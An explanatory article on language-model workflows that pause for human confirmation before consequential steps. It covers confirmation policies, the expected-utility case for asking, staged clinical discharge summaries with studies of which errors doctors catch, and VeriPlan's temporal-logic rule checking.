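# Language-model workflows that ask the user to confirm consequential steps

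## How a guided workflow works and where it stops for approval

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Once a developer connects it to other software, its output can also change a database, make a payment or send an email. One way to limit these actions is a guided workflow, which runs the model through steps whose order and permitted actions are set in advance, either by a designer or by a plan the user has approved. At confirmation points, the workflow stops until a person approves, edits or rejects the next step.

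Designers add confirmation points so that users can catch a mistake before it affects a customer, a bank or a machine. Whether this works depends on whether the user reads the request closely or dismisses it like a cookie banner. The same button can therefore prevent real harm in one system but not in another, for reasons that aren't obvious from the button itself.

### One corrected order

Suppose a café owner has ordered 40 cases of paper cups from a supplier, Harlow, when she needed 14. She tells an assistant that she got the cups order wrong and it should be 14. A guided workflow might handle this in four steps: fill in a form, draft an email, stop for the owner's approval, and send the email.

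The first prompt gives the model her message and the café's recent orders, with instructions to fill a template, which is a fixed form with named slots:

| Slot | Value the model fills in |
|---|---|
| Supplier | Harlow |
| Order number | 1182 |
| Item | Paper cups, case |
| Quantity ordered | 40 |
| Correct quantity | 14 |
| Send to | Harlow's orders desk |

Because the slots have names, ordinary code can check that order 1182 exists, that it is an order to Harlow for 40 cases, and that the new quantity is a whole number. If the checks pass, the workflow sends the model a second prompt containing only the filled form and a request for a short email.

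In a prompt chain, each prompt works on the output of the one before it. Anthropic's developer guide *Building effective agents* recommends chains for tasks that split cleanly into fixed parts. A chain takes longer than a single prompt, but each call gives the model an easier task, and a programmer can add a check between any two calls. Aalto University's teaching text *Prompt Chaining* notes that the results between steps are easier to inspect, but an early error can spread to every later step. For example, if the first prompt produced 41 instead of 14, code that checks only for a whole number would accept it, and the second prompt would produce a fluent email asking for 41 cases.

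The filled form is an intermediate representation, a readable or machine-checkable format for storing a result between steps. An outline, a list of rules or a file of robot commands can also serve this purpose. Choosing a format involves a trade-off between how much it can express and how many users can read it. In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) describe a Microsoft Research prototype that carries out tasks on the web. They chose to store its plans as lists of steps in plain language. A Python program could have expressed more complicated plans, but fewer users could have read it.

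The workflow now stops and shows the owner the recipient, the draft, and the old and new quantities. Harlow has received nothing yet. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, the documentation of a toolkit for building such systems, explains how this pause works. The software compares each action the model proposes with a policy written by the developer. If the policy requires review, the software halts the run, saves its state, and resumes from that point when an answer arrives.

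The person can give three answers:

- Approve: the email goes out exactly as proposed.
- Edit: the owner changes something, say the recipient, and the changed version goes out. Her edit still has to fit the slots.
- Reject: the email does not go out, and the model receives her reason, if she gives one.

When a reviewer edits an email before it goes out, the model's record of the conversation still contains the version it proposed, not the one that was sent. The toolkit therefore adds a note that a reviewer replaced the call and that the model should not repeat the original. LangChain still advises small edits, since a large one may lead the model to reevaluate its approach and run the action again. In the café's case, that could mean a second email to Harlow.

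The toolkit also has a fourth answer, for replying to a question from the model. Developers should not use it for refusals, because the model receives the reply as a successful result. If an owner typed "no, don't" into that box, the email would not go out, but the model would carry on as if it had been sent. Developers can also write a condition for when to pause, which the software tests again on resuming. If the condition no longer calls for a pause, the action runs regardless of the reviewer's answer, even a rejection.

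### Workflows and agents

Anthropic distinguishes workflows, in which prewritten code decides the path, from agents, in which the model directs its own steps and tool use. An agent told to solve the cups problem would get access to the mailbox, the order book and perhaps Harlow's website. It might send an email, and it might also cancel the order on the website and place a new one.

That freedom is sometimes useful. If Harlow has already shipped the cups, an agent can discover this and arrange a return, while the fixed workflow still sends its now useless email. But nobody knows beforehand which actions an agent will take, so the designer has to write a confirmation policy covering every tool it might use, rather than put one confirmation point before one email.

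IMDA, a Singapore government agency, says in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that telling an agent in its prompt to follow a procedure is a weak substitute for fixing the procedure in code. It adds that most systems in companies combine fixed rules with some autonomy. Magentic-UI is one such hybrid. The model writes a plan, the user edits or accepts it, and the system follows the accepted steps. If the plan needs to change partway through, the system asks the user to approve the new one. Between approvals, it is a guided workflow, even though no designer wrote the sequence of steps.

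### Approving a plan, a step or a finished product

Plan approval means confirming a whole proposed sequence before any of it runs. The café owner might see a plan to find the order, draft a correction, email Harlow and update the order book, and can object at this point that Harlow only takes changes by phone. Mozannar and colleagues give a similar example, in which a plan says to look on Amazon for a laptop's official charger, and a user who knows that it is sold only on the maker's site can correct the plan. Plan approval cannot catch the 41 in the email, because the email has not been written yet.

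Step approval means confirming one action just before it runs, when the user can see the actual recipient and number on the screen. But a single action shows little of the purpose behind it, and a long task can produce dozens of requests. That invites approval fatigue, in which users pay less attention after many requests, most of them harmless.

Sign-off means confirming a finished product before someone sends, publishes or files it. The Singapore framework describes a system at the accountancy firm PwC that drafts sections of internal reports from standard templates. Specialists check each draft for accuracy and completeness and approve it before anyone relies on it. With a short email, one click may give both sign-off and step approval, but these are separate checks. The owner can correctly approve the text and still not notice that the email is addressed to the wrong supplier.

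### Which steps are consequential

A guided workflow should ask for confirmation only before consequential steps, because confirming every step would make it slower than doing the job by hand. A step is consequential if it has an effect outside the workflow, is hard to reverse, and would cause serious problems if it were wrong. Saving a draft has no outside effect. Adding an item to an online basket does, but a click undoes it. A thank-you note with a typo can't be taken back, but the typo does little harm. An email that commits the café to 41 cases of cups meets all three conditions, at least if the café is small.

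Software needs a way to recognise consequential steps. Magentic-UI's developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file is always irreversible, so the user must approve it. Scrolling is never irreversible, so it runs without approval. Clicking a button may be irreversible, since the button could open a menu or buy a flight, so a second language model judges whether to ask the user.

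The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting models to outside tools, lets a tool's maker label whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it reaches outside systems. A tool with no labels counts as risky on all four. The labels are only hints, since a dishonest maker can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files. Accurate labels can also mislead. The protocol uses "destructive" as the opposite of "additive", and sending an email is additive, so a program that asked only before destructive actions could send the cups email without asking. IMDA lists sending communications as an irreversible action, along with making payments and permanently deleting data, and that seems the better classification for deciding when to ask.

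### When asking pays

Asking also takes a few seconds and interrupts the user's train of thought. Eric Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes how to weigh these drawbacks in interfaces where either the person or the software may start the next step. His example was LookOut, a program that scanned the email a user had open and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct and save.

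The choice goes to whichever option has the highest expected utility. Write p for the probability that the user wants the service. The expected utility of acting is then

p × (value of acting when wanted) + (1 − p) × (value of acting when unwanted)

and asking and doing nothing have formulas of the same form. With some invented values on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | User wants it | User does not want it |
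|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 0.9 |

If the user wants the service, asking is a little worse than acting because it causes a delay. If the user doesn't want it, asking is much better. Setting the formulas equal in pairs gives two thresholds for the probability that the user wants the service. The program should do nothing below about 0.29, ask between the two thresholds, and act above 0.875. These thresholds vary with circumstances. For example, an unwanted action does more damage when the user is concentrating on other work, so the threshold for acting should be higher.

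The café owner's case is slightly different, since she has already said what she wants. The doubt is about whether the proposed email is right. For that situation Horvitz's comparison reduces to a simple rule, which is a simplification made here and not a formula of his. Without a question, the expected loss is the chance of error times the loss an error causes. With a question, the person stops some share of the errors, the catch rate, and only the rest do damage, but every question has its cost. So asking pays when

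catch rate × chance of error × loss > cost of asking.

Suppose an email has a 2% chance of containing an error, sending the error causes a loss of 200, and each question to the owner causes a loss of 1 in the same unit. Sending without asking loses 0.02 × 200 = 4 on average. If the owner catches nine errors in ten, asking prevents 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 of that loss, so the workflow should ask. If she catches one in ten, asking prevents only 0.4, which is less than the loss from the question itself. The workflow should ask only if she catches more than a quarter of the errors.

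The rule assumes that correcting a caught error takes no effort and that she never rejects an email that was fine. It also treats all errors as equally serious, though a tired reader may well catch the typos and miss the wrong quantity. Finally, it assumes a fixed catch rate, although each extra question may lower her attention to the next.

The rule also doesn't apply where the system has no permission to act. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) extends Horvitz's comparison to language-model agents and holds that no expected benefit can make up for missing authorisation. If the owner never allowed the assistant to make payments, it has to ask before making one, even if the comparison favours going ahead.

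*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies a related calculation to questions that seek missing information. Its agent asks only if the expected improvement in its eventual choice outweighs the burden on the user. By this measure, an answer that could not change the choice has no value. The same applies to a confirmation if the owner would press "approve" whatever was on the screen, because her approval gives the software no information.

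The catch rate in the rule is hard to measure because a workflow's ordinary records do not contain it. IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or change proposals, and treats a low figure as a possible sign of rubber-stamping. But a low figure can also mean that few proposals contain errors. Two rejections in a thousand emails could come from a careless reader who catches one error in ten when 2% of the emails are wrong, or from a perfect reader when 0.2% are wrong. To tell these cases apart, someone has to know which emails contained errors, either by planting some or by checking afterwards.

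## Prompt chains that users can edit, and summaries built in stages

The café owner saw only the last result of her prompt chain, a draft email. If the workflow had also shown her the filled form, she could have corrected a wrong quantity before the model used it in the email. Since 2021, researchers have been building chains that people can open and change between steps. Hospitals now use related workflows to draft summaries of patients' records. A doctor reads and signs each summary, so studies of these drafts give some idea of which errors people catch when they sign off.

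### Editing between the steps

Editable chains go back to a research project at Google. In *PromptChainer*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) summarise their earlier work, which defined a set of basic operations for the individual steps. Some operations sort the input into categories, others draw information or ideas out of the model, and the rest reorganise existing text, for instance by splitting it into points or composing points into a paragraph.

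Suppose a customer sends the café owner a long complaint about cold coffee, a slow queue and a broken chair. The first step in the chain splits the message into separate complaints, the second suggests a remedy for each, and the last writes a reply. A single prompt would give her only the finished reply, and she would have to check for herself whether it answered everything. The chain also shows her the three complaints with a remedy beside each. If the model suggests a month of free lunches for the broken chair, she can delete that remedy and rerun only the last step. She can also change the chain itself, for example by adding a step that shortens the reply.

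Twenty people tried the Google system with and without chaining. Chaining improved the quality of their results, and they rated the chained system as significantly more transparent, easier to control and more collaborative. They also tested steps one at a time. When a final text looked odd, a user could run a single step to see if it was the cause. The ratings measure how much control people felt they had, but they don't show what share of errors people caught.

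PromptChainer, the follow-up, is a tool for building chains that shows each step as a box and each hand-over as a line between boxes. Three designers and a developer at Google each used it to build a chain of five or six steps from their own ideas within an hour-long session. Four participants are too few to show much about the tool, but earlier pilot work revealed another problem with chains besides the spread of early errors. A small change to one prompt can turn its output from short phrases into a numbered list, which breaks the next step because it is designed to take phrases. The tool therefore lets a builder pause the chain after any step and edit the output before it moves on.

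Builders can also add a step where the end user edits the data. One participant noticed that the model's first idea for a story was often not his favourite, so his chain produced three outlines, and he picked and refined one before the model wrote any paragraphs. This step is close to a confirmation point, although its purpose was to improve the story rather than to prevent harm.

These chains ran on LaMDA, a Google model roughly as capable as GPT-3. Wu and colleagues cited its lack of multi-step reasoning as one reason to split tasks up. Today's models can do in one prompt what then took several, including the complaint letter. But even in 2022, one of the four participants split a task he knew a single prompt could do, because he wanted to swap parts later. Separate steps also let people inspect the work along the way. Merging five steps into one removes four places where a person could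 check the work, but also four hand-overs where something could go wrong.

### A summary in six steps

When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor writes a discharge summary for the family doctor and anyone else who takes over the care. Its central part, the hospital course, explains what happened during the stay and why. Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues (2026) describe why this is laborious in *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*. One doctor often has to write up a whole team's care from admission notes, ward round entries, operation notes and test results, and about 80% of the record is free text.

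A staged workflow for this job might have six steps. The table follows one fact about an invented patient through them. She is in hospital for a hip operation, and her doctors stop her blood thinner on the third day because of bleeding.

| Step | What happens | The blood thinner |
|---|---|---|
| Split | Code cuts the record into pieces that fit into a prompt | The note from day 3 is in the second piece |
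| Extract | The model fills a template for each piece | "Medicines stopped: blood thinner, day 3, bleeding. Restart: decide at clinic" |
| Merge | The model combines the templates, removes repeats and sorts by date | One entry remains |
| Draft | The model writes the hospital course from the merged template | One sentence tells the family doctor |
| Check | Code or a second model compares the draft with the sources | The sentence matches the note from day 3 |
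| Sign off | The doctor reads, edits and signs | The doctor sees the sentence |

A well-known precursor of this method is *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), in which Wu, Ouyang and colleagues wanted to train a model on a task that takes people too long to judge. (This is Jeff Wu of OpenAI, not Tongshuang Wu of PromptChainer.) The books averaged more than 100,000 words, but the model could take in only 2,048 tokens (word fragments) at a time, or very roughly 1,500 words.

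Code cut each book into chunks, and the model summarised every chunk. The code then joined the summaries, typically ten to thirteen at a time, and the model summarised the joined text. This continued until one summary was left. Each prompt also included earlier summaries from the same level, to give later passages context. A person could judge each small summary without reading the book, and each judgement on a whole book would have cost more than 50 times as much to collect.

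The team tested the finished summaries on 40 popular books from 2020. Two people read each book, wrote a summary and rated the model's summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15% scored 5, which human summaries sometimes scored too. On average, the model's summaries were still significantly worse than the human ones. They also scored well below the small summaries they were built from, because errors from every level carry into the final summary.

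In one of the paper's examples, from *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the heroine for her hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he means a dance. The model saw only the passage and wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage". The next level of summary is then written from input that includes this mistake. Summarizing in stages can also lose a theme that builds gradually. A growing resentment may be a main theme of the book but show only in small details, each too minor for a chapter summary.

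A person with access to all the levels can trace an isolated fact in the final summary back to the passage it came from. That would expose the marriage proposal, but it doesn't help with the resentment, because the final summary contains nothing to trace. The ratings of the small summaries could also miss omissions, because raters compared each summary with the text the model had received at that step, not with the book. A second-level summary could therefore get full marks even if it lacked an event that the first level had dropped.

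### What hospitals have measured

Around the end of 2023, language models still had to summarise a hospital record in stages. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) tested a tool that the software company Epic had built into the patient records of NYU Langone Health in New York. GPT-3.5 summarised every eligible note of more than 500 characters. GPT-4 combined these into daily summaries, described what had changed from each day to the next, and wrote the hospital course mostly from those changes. The summaries of summaries frequently put events in the wrong order. Newer models accept much longer inputs, which made these stages unnecessary.

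By April 2025, the version of Epic's tool at the university hospital in Groningen used GPT-4o, which takes 128,000 tokens. Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* that most patients' notes fitted into a single request. The longest records are still processed in stages. At Imperial College Healthcare, a group of five London hospitals, some records exceeded that limit. Carenzo and colleagues cut those into five overlapping chunks, asked the model to remove repetition without changing the wording or the order, and joined the results before drafting.

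The New York study compared doctors' original hospital courses with the tool's versions for 100 admissions of four to eight days. Junior doctors spent ten minutes with the patient's record and then had three minutes to improve each version, without being told who or what had written it. They changed 31.5% of the model's text and 44.8% of the doctors' text, measured by characters added, removed or replaced. So the model's drafts were, if anything, closer to what the hospital wanted.

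Senior doctors then compared the edited versions in 200 blind ratings and found the model-based ones more complete. But the doctor-based version had fewer confabulations (invented or wrong statements) in 52 ratings, while the model-based version had fewer in only 19. Most of these differences were slight, but even after rewriting almost a third of the model's text, the junior doctors left more false statements in it than in their colleagues' text. Small and colleagues call this the first evidence that such drafts may lead doctors who are short of time to make more documentation errors than they do now. They add that the three-minute limit may have inflated the number of errors.

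The share of text a doctor changes is thus a poor measure of the catch rate, since much editing is about style or local custom. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, watched nine eye doctors answer 144 patient questions about cataract surgery. Much of the editing adapted generic answers to local practice and to what patients expect. The drafts were mostly accurate, but the doctors showed some automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily. Telling the model what to change took less effort than changing the text by hand, but it introduced errors. A doctor who edits by instruction adds another model step after her own review, so she has to read the draft again.

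Whether review improves a draft seems to depend on how good the draft was. Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, ran a small randomised trial with 17 doctors in the eye department of Kyoto University Hospital. A small, fast model extracted facts from six simulated patient records into a template, and one group of doctors edited the result. The other group filled in the same template by hand. Specialists who did not know the groups scored the discharge summaries out of 10:

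| Document | Model's draft, unedited | Doctor alone | Draft edited by a doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | 6.0 | 6.9 | 7.8 |
| Referral letter | 5.3 | 6.8 | 8.0 |

The drafts scored lowest before editing and highest after it. In the main analysis, the edited drafts' advantage over a doctor working alone was statistically significant only for referral letters. Only one specialist scored each case, so it is unclear how far another would have agreed.

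Editing achieved less in Seoul. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model on 592 of their own hospital's emergency cases, and six doctors then used its drafts for 50 other patients. Raters gave the unedited drafts 4.34 out of 5 for completeness and 4.45 for correctness. After editing, completeness fell to 4.23 and correctness to 4.38, while conciseness rose from 3.98 to 4.23. Notes the doctors wrote without a draft scored lower than the edited ones on all three measures. Most likely, the doctors cut text to make the notes shorter and lost a few useful facts during their review.

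Reviewing a draft does not always save time. In Seoul, the median note took 32 seconds with a draft and 69.5 seconds without one. But each doctor had already written notes by hand for the same 50 patients, then taken an hour's break, so familiarity with the cases may explain some of the gain. In Kyoto, editing a discharge summary took about a minute less than writing one, while editing a referral letter took almost a minute more. Neither difference was statistically significant. Takayama and colleagues suggest that referral letters vary more, so a rigid template leaves the doctor with more to rewrite.

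The London study tested sign-off most directly, by asking junior doctors whether they would be willing to sign their name to the summary. In the final test on nine patients, they said yes for three, yes with minor changes for five, and no for one. The doctors, who had the source notes, judged the clinical summary inaccurate in two of the nine cases, so a doctor was willing to sign at least one inaccurate summary, perhaps after a correction. Nine cases are too few for a reliable percentage. During development, refusals fell from 20 of 43 to 7 of 39, but the researchers had improved the prompt and added the "minor changes" answer at the same time.

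### Missing facts and invented facts

An invented fact at least appears in the draft, where a doctor can see it. In Seoul, an audit of the 50 drafts found one confabulation, a record of a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors deleted it, and the least experienced left it in. One error is too few to estimate a catch rate, but a doctor can catch this kind by reading "splint", recalling or looking up the patient, and finding that there was no splint.

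This doesn't happen when the draft leaves something out. Suppose the extraction step misses the note about the blood thinner. The merged template has no entry for it, and the model writes that the patient recovered well from her hip operation and went home on day 6. Every statement is true and supported by the sources, so checking the draft against them reveals no error. To notice the gap, the doctor has to remember the bleeding or go back through the notes, which is the work the draft was supposed to save.

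The same audit found omissions in 6 of the 50 drafts. For the splint, Song and colleagues checked whether each doctor had corrected the draft, but for the omissions they checked the notes the doctors had written by hand, so the audit gives no catch rate for omissions. In 21 of 36 cases, the doctor had left out the same item as the draft. Song and colleagues plausibly conclude that these items were probably not critical to safety, but the overlap also means that a doctor's own note is an unreliable guide to what a draft lacks.

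Yet researchers often use such notes as the standard. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) studies edits to hospital courses that a model drafts from all of a patient's notes. Its annotators count an edit as reasonable only if it brings the draft closer to a clinician's reference version, for example by adding a detail that the reference supports. An edit that restores the blood thinner doesn't count as reasonable if the reference also lacks it.

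In Groningen, Mehri and colleagues collected 292 pairs of summaries, one written by a doctor and one by the model without any editing, and two clinicians rated each pair without knowing which was which. The overall scores were the same. The model's summaries were shorter and slightly less complete, and 20 of them scored 2 or less out of 5 for completeness. Ten of those 20 lacked part of the clinical course and nine lacked the plan for further treatment. Both raters would have trusted 249 of the model's summaries and 279 of the doctors'.

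The raters reported no invented facts, but they did not have the full patient records, so a plausible invention could have gone unnoticed. They could more easily find omissions, because they would notice a plan that appeared in only one of the two summaries. Groningen's live system requires clinicians to review and edit each draft, but they have no second summary to compare it with.

Some facts never reach the model. The Seoul tool reads the first emergency record plus either the request for a specialist or the list of prescriptions, so anything that appears only in another document can't get into the draft. The New York tool skipped notes of 500 characters or fewer. In Groningen, the model received laboratory results and scans only if someone had mentioned them in a note. In London, the team removed some nursing notes that its doctors agreed added little. These choices are sensible for the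 average patient, but the New York cut-off would exclude a short note such as "stop blood thinner, bleeding", and the doctor who signs the summary may not know about the cut-off.

The usual remedy is to link statements to their sources. Epic's tool has gained citations to the clinical notes since the New York study. *LCDS* (2025), a Chinese system for discharge summaries, matches parts of the record with parts of the summary by text similarity, applies logical rules for each clinical field, and shows experts where each piece of content came from. Such links make it much quicker to check an invented splint, but they don't help with a missing blood thinner because there is no statement to link. The LCDS model is also trained on the experts' corrected summaries, so any omission they overlook ends up in its training data.

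A second reader can show how much the first one missed. Heilmeyer, Lyssenko and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice*, followed 27 eye clinicians in Freiburg over 12 months and counted the revisions that letters still needed after a senior doctor had checked them. This method works in ordinary practice, without planted errors. But the senior doctor also starts from a finished letter, so the count probably excludes many of the omissions that the first reader missed.

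### One check at the end or one after extraction

Some invented numbers show how much the place of the check matters. Suppose a record contains 100 facts that belong in the summary, and that splitting, extracting, merging and drafting each pass on 97% of the facts they receive. The share that reaches the draft is

0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.97⁴ ≈ 0.89

so 11 or 12 facts are missing, although every stage looks reliable by itself. About half of them disappear during splitting and extraction.

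If the doctor sees only the finished draft, she has to notice gaps from memory or by rereading the record. Suppose she notices one in five. She then restores about 2.3 facts and signs a summary that lacks 9.2. The workflow could instead stop after extraction and show her each filled template beside the part of the record it came from. Gaps are easier to notice there, because an empty "medicines stopped" slot sits next to the note about stopping a medicine. Suppose she now notices four in five. She restores 4.7 of the 5.9 facts lost so far. Merging and drafting then lose another 5.8, so the summary lacks 7.0.

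The filled template lists what the draft should contain, so after she approves it, a program can also check the draft against it and flag any missing entries. Without the template, the program could compare the draft only with the raw record, most of which rightly stays out of the summary. Suppose the program finds nine in ten of the facts lost in merging and drafting, and the workflow puts them back.

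| Checks in the workflow | Facts missing from the final summary, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 11.5 |
| Sign-off only | 9.2 |
| After extraction only | 7.0 |
| After extraction and at sign-off | 5.6 |
| After extraction and at sign-off, with the program in between | 1.4 |

The ranking depends on the catch rates. If the doctor noticed more than about 39% of all gaps at sign-off, a single check at the end would beat a single check after extraction. A doctor who has looked after the patient all week might notice that many, but one who is covering for a colleague probably wouldn't.

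The calculation also treats every loss as final and independent of the others. Real records repeat information, so if the model misses the blood thinner in one note, it may pick it up from the next day's. But if the template has no slot for stopped medicines, they are lost from every piece of the record, however often they appear.

Checking after extraction also takes time, since the doctor has to read source text that the workflow was meant to spare her. For a three-week stay, approving every template might take longer than writing the summary. The designer could limit the check to slots where missing information could harm the patient, such as medicines started or stopped, allergies, pending test results and the follow-up plan. Choosing where to ask for confirmation means weighing the doctor's time against the errors the check prevents.

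With a newer model, a single request covering the whole record might lose only 3 of the 100 facts. A sign-off with the same one-in-five catch rate would then leave 2.4 missing, which is better than every staged version in the table except the last and takes far less effort. But a single request produces no template, so the doctor must again judge a fluent text from memory. A designer could keep some of the saved effort and give the doctor more than memory to rely on by drafting the summary in one request and extracting the critical slots separately. The program would then compare the two and tell the doctor if, for example, a stopped blood thinner in the record is missing from the draft.

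## VeriPlan: confirming the rules before the plan is checked

In VeriPlan, the user approves a list of rules, and software tests whether each plan the model drafts follows them. This is similar to the hospital example, where a program could compare a draft summary with a list the doctor had already approved. Lee, Porfirio and colleagues (*VeriPlan*, 2025) built the system for everyday planning, such as cooking for guests with different diets or fitting writing, tennis and school pick-ups into one week.

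A request goes through six steps:

1. GPT-4 drafts a plan from the user's request.
2. A rule translator, which also runs on GPT-4, picks out the user's requirements and fits each one into a template. There are six kinds, for fixed times, order, events that belong together, conditions, exclusions and rules about the whole plan.
3. The translator turns the filled templates into formulas and the formulas back into plain words. The user ticks the rules that are right and can ask for a new translation of the others. Only ticked rules count.
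4. The user sets a slider for each rule, up to 100% for one that the plan must not break.
5. GPT-4 translates the draft plan into code for a model checker, a program that goes through every state a system can reach and tests whether the rules hold.
6. The user and the model both receive a list of broken rules. The model tries again, up to three drafts in all, and then the user can change the rules or the sliders.

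### Before, eventually and never

The formulas use linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about a sequence of moments. Engineers also use it to check robots' plans. Three everyday rules show the main symbols:

| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Don't brown the meatballs before mixing the ingredients | ¬brown U mix |
| Serve the cheesecake eventually | F serve |
| Never leave the oven on with nobody at home | G ¬(oven on ∧ nobody home) |

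F means "at some moment from now on", G means "at every moment from now on", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". U means "until", so the first formula requires that nobody browns the meatballs until the mixing happens, and that the mixing eventually happens. If the right-hand side of an "until" is true at the first moment, the whole formula is true, whatever happens afterwards.

### Escorting three people one at a time

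In the paper's main example, a family counsellor has to bring three relatives from a waiting room to a counselling room. The paper numbers them, but names are easier to follow, so call them Ana, Ben and Carl. Under the hospital's safety rules they can only move with the counsellor, and she can escort only one person at a time. Ben is in conflict with both of the others, so she can't leave him alone with Ana or with Carl. This is the old puzzle about the farmer, the wolf, the goat and the cabbage, with Ben as the goat. Seven moves solve it:

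| The counsellor's move | Waiting room afterwards | Counselling room afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Escorts Ben across | Ana, Carl | Counsellor, Ben |
| 2. Goes back alone | Counsellor, Ana, Carl | Ben |
| 3. Escorts Ana across | Carl | Counsellor, Ana, Ben |
| 4. Takes Ben back | Counsellor, Ben, Carl | Ana |
| 5. Escorts Carl across | Ben | Counsellor, Ana, Carl |
| 6. Goes back alone | Counsellor, Ben | Ana, Carl |
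| 7. Escorts Ben across | Nobody | Everyone |

Move 4 is easy to overlook. One VeriPlan user had not thought of bringing anyone back to the waiting room until they saw it in a draft plan.

Without that move, a plan might take Ben across, then Ana, then Carl. This would leave Ana and Ben alone in the counselling room when the counsellor goes back for Carl. A reader who is thinking about the people still waiting could easily miss this, because everyone has an escort, only one person moves at a time, and Ben leaves first, which prevents a quarrel in the waiting room. A model checker would catch the problem if it had the right rule, because it tests both rooms after every move.

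The paper's printed formula for this rule is wrong. It requires that Ben never shares the waiting room with Ana or Carl until all four people are in the waiting room. All four are there at the start, so the formula is true immediately and every plan passes. Even without the faulty "until", the formula would miss Ana and Ben being together in the other room, because it covers only the waiting room. The paper's English wording of the rule is correct, so a user who saw only that wording could reasonably tick it.

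The sliders add another risk. In the paper's walk-through, the first few drafts fail, and the user lowers one rule to 50% because the counsellor could perhaps escort Ana and Carl together. This gives a shorter plan, in which the counsellor takes both of them across and goes back for Ben, but it breaks a hospital safety rule, while the seven-move plan breaks none. The checker only shows that a particular draft failed, not that every possible plan would. VeriPlan also checks each draft against a sample of the rules, and lowering a rule's setting makes it less likely to be included. If the rule is left out, the user gets no warning when a plan breaks it.

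### What twelve users thought of it

Lee and colleagues tested VeriPlan with 12 people from university mailing lists. Each worked on two of three tasks (the escort puzzle, a dinner party and a weekly schedule) and used four versions of the system in random order: the full system, one without sliders, one without the rule translator that lets users check and correct the rules, and the language model alone. After each version, participants rated the model's performance, the system's usefulness and ease of use, and their satisfaction with it on seven-point scales.

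The full system scored significantly higher than the model alone on performance, usefulness and satisfaction. It also scored higher than the version without the translator on all three measures (p ≤ 0.009). Removing the sliders made a significant difference only to usefulness, and that difference was barely significant (p = 0.047). Ease of use did not differ significantly between versions.

Without the translator, five of the 12 participants gave up after at most two attempts because the system had misread their rules and they couldn't correct it. One of them pointed out that if the rules were wrong, he would have to double-check every plan anyway. Seven people found the sliders useful for flexible tasks, such as planning a weekly schedule, but four couldn't tell what a given percentage did.

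These results measure opinions. The study did not report how many final plans were correct or how many wrong rules people ticked, so it does not show how often people caught mistakes. The researchers also built and tested the templates on the same three tasks, so the translator may do worse on other requests.

### Confirming what you meant

A user who ticks a rule in VeriPlan confirms the meaning of her request, not an action, since VeriPlan doesn't carry any out. This is a sensible use of her attention because she reads each rule once and the checker applies it to every draft. A plan for a dinner party can easily have 18 steps, and the model may draft it three times, but she only has to confirm "no gluten for Sam" once. She is also the only person who knows what she meant. A plan can still pass the checker and be bad if a rule is mistranslated or if she leaves out a rule that matters.

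Mistranslation is common enough to matter. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, had six models translate 15 requirements from software documents five times each, and judged the formulas by hand. The best model, GPT 5.2, was right 83% of the time. One requirement allowed a manual override except under two special conditions, and on average the models translated it correctly only 17% of the time. A typical wrong formula required the override to be available when neither condition held but did not forbid it when one of them did, so a system that broke the requirement could still pass.

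Newer models translate more accurately. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Opus 5.5 correctly translated 97.2% of commands for a mine rover, but only 74.0% of sentences from a test with more deeply nested rules. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.2% and 73.3%. Even at 97.2% accuracy, a list of ten rules has about a one in four chance of containing at least one mistake if errors are independent (1 − 0.972¹⁰ ≈ 0.25).

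The tick boxes are meant to catch these mistakes, but users may miss a small one because they read a model's description of the formula. In *U-Define*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested VeriPlan's successor, which drops the templates and translates rules directly. One user's rule was that the cook must get a snack during the cooking, but the formula required only that the cook get one at some point. If the screen then shows "the cook gets a snack", a user in a hurry may tick it, and a plan with a snack after dinner would pass. *U-Define* therefore recommends showing which of the user's phrases became which part of the formula, so that users could see that "during the cooking" had no matching part. An earlier tool, *nl2spec* (2023), does this and lets users correct a translation piece by piece.

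VeriPlan's users confirm the translated rules but not the translated plan, which can also contain errors. GPT-4 has to convert the plan into code before the checker can process it. In the *U-Define* tests, "dice tomatoes and basil" became a preparation step instead of a chopping step, so a correct rule about chopping would not have applied to it.

It is also hard to judge whether a list of rules is good enough. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, showed 62 people a board for a game of capture the flag, along with rules in a related logic, and asked whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win. With three possible answers, they were right 45% of the time, and they did no better with English wording than with raw formulas. They tended to approve the rules. They were right more often than wrong when the rules were adequate, but the reverse was true when the rules allowed a loss. They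 were about equally confident either way. VeriPlan's users have an easier job, since they compare one sentence at a time with their own wishes, but that comparison can't reveal a rule that is missing from the list. To find a missing rule, the user has to ask what could still go wrong if the plan obeys every rule, which is the same question the people in the game faced.

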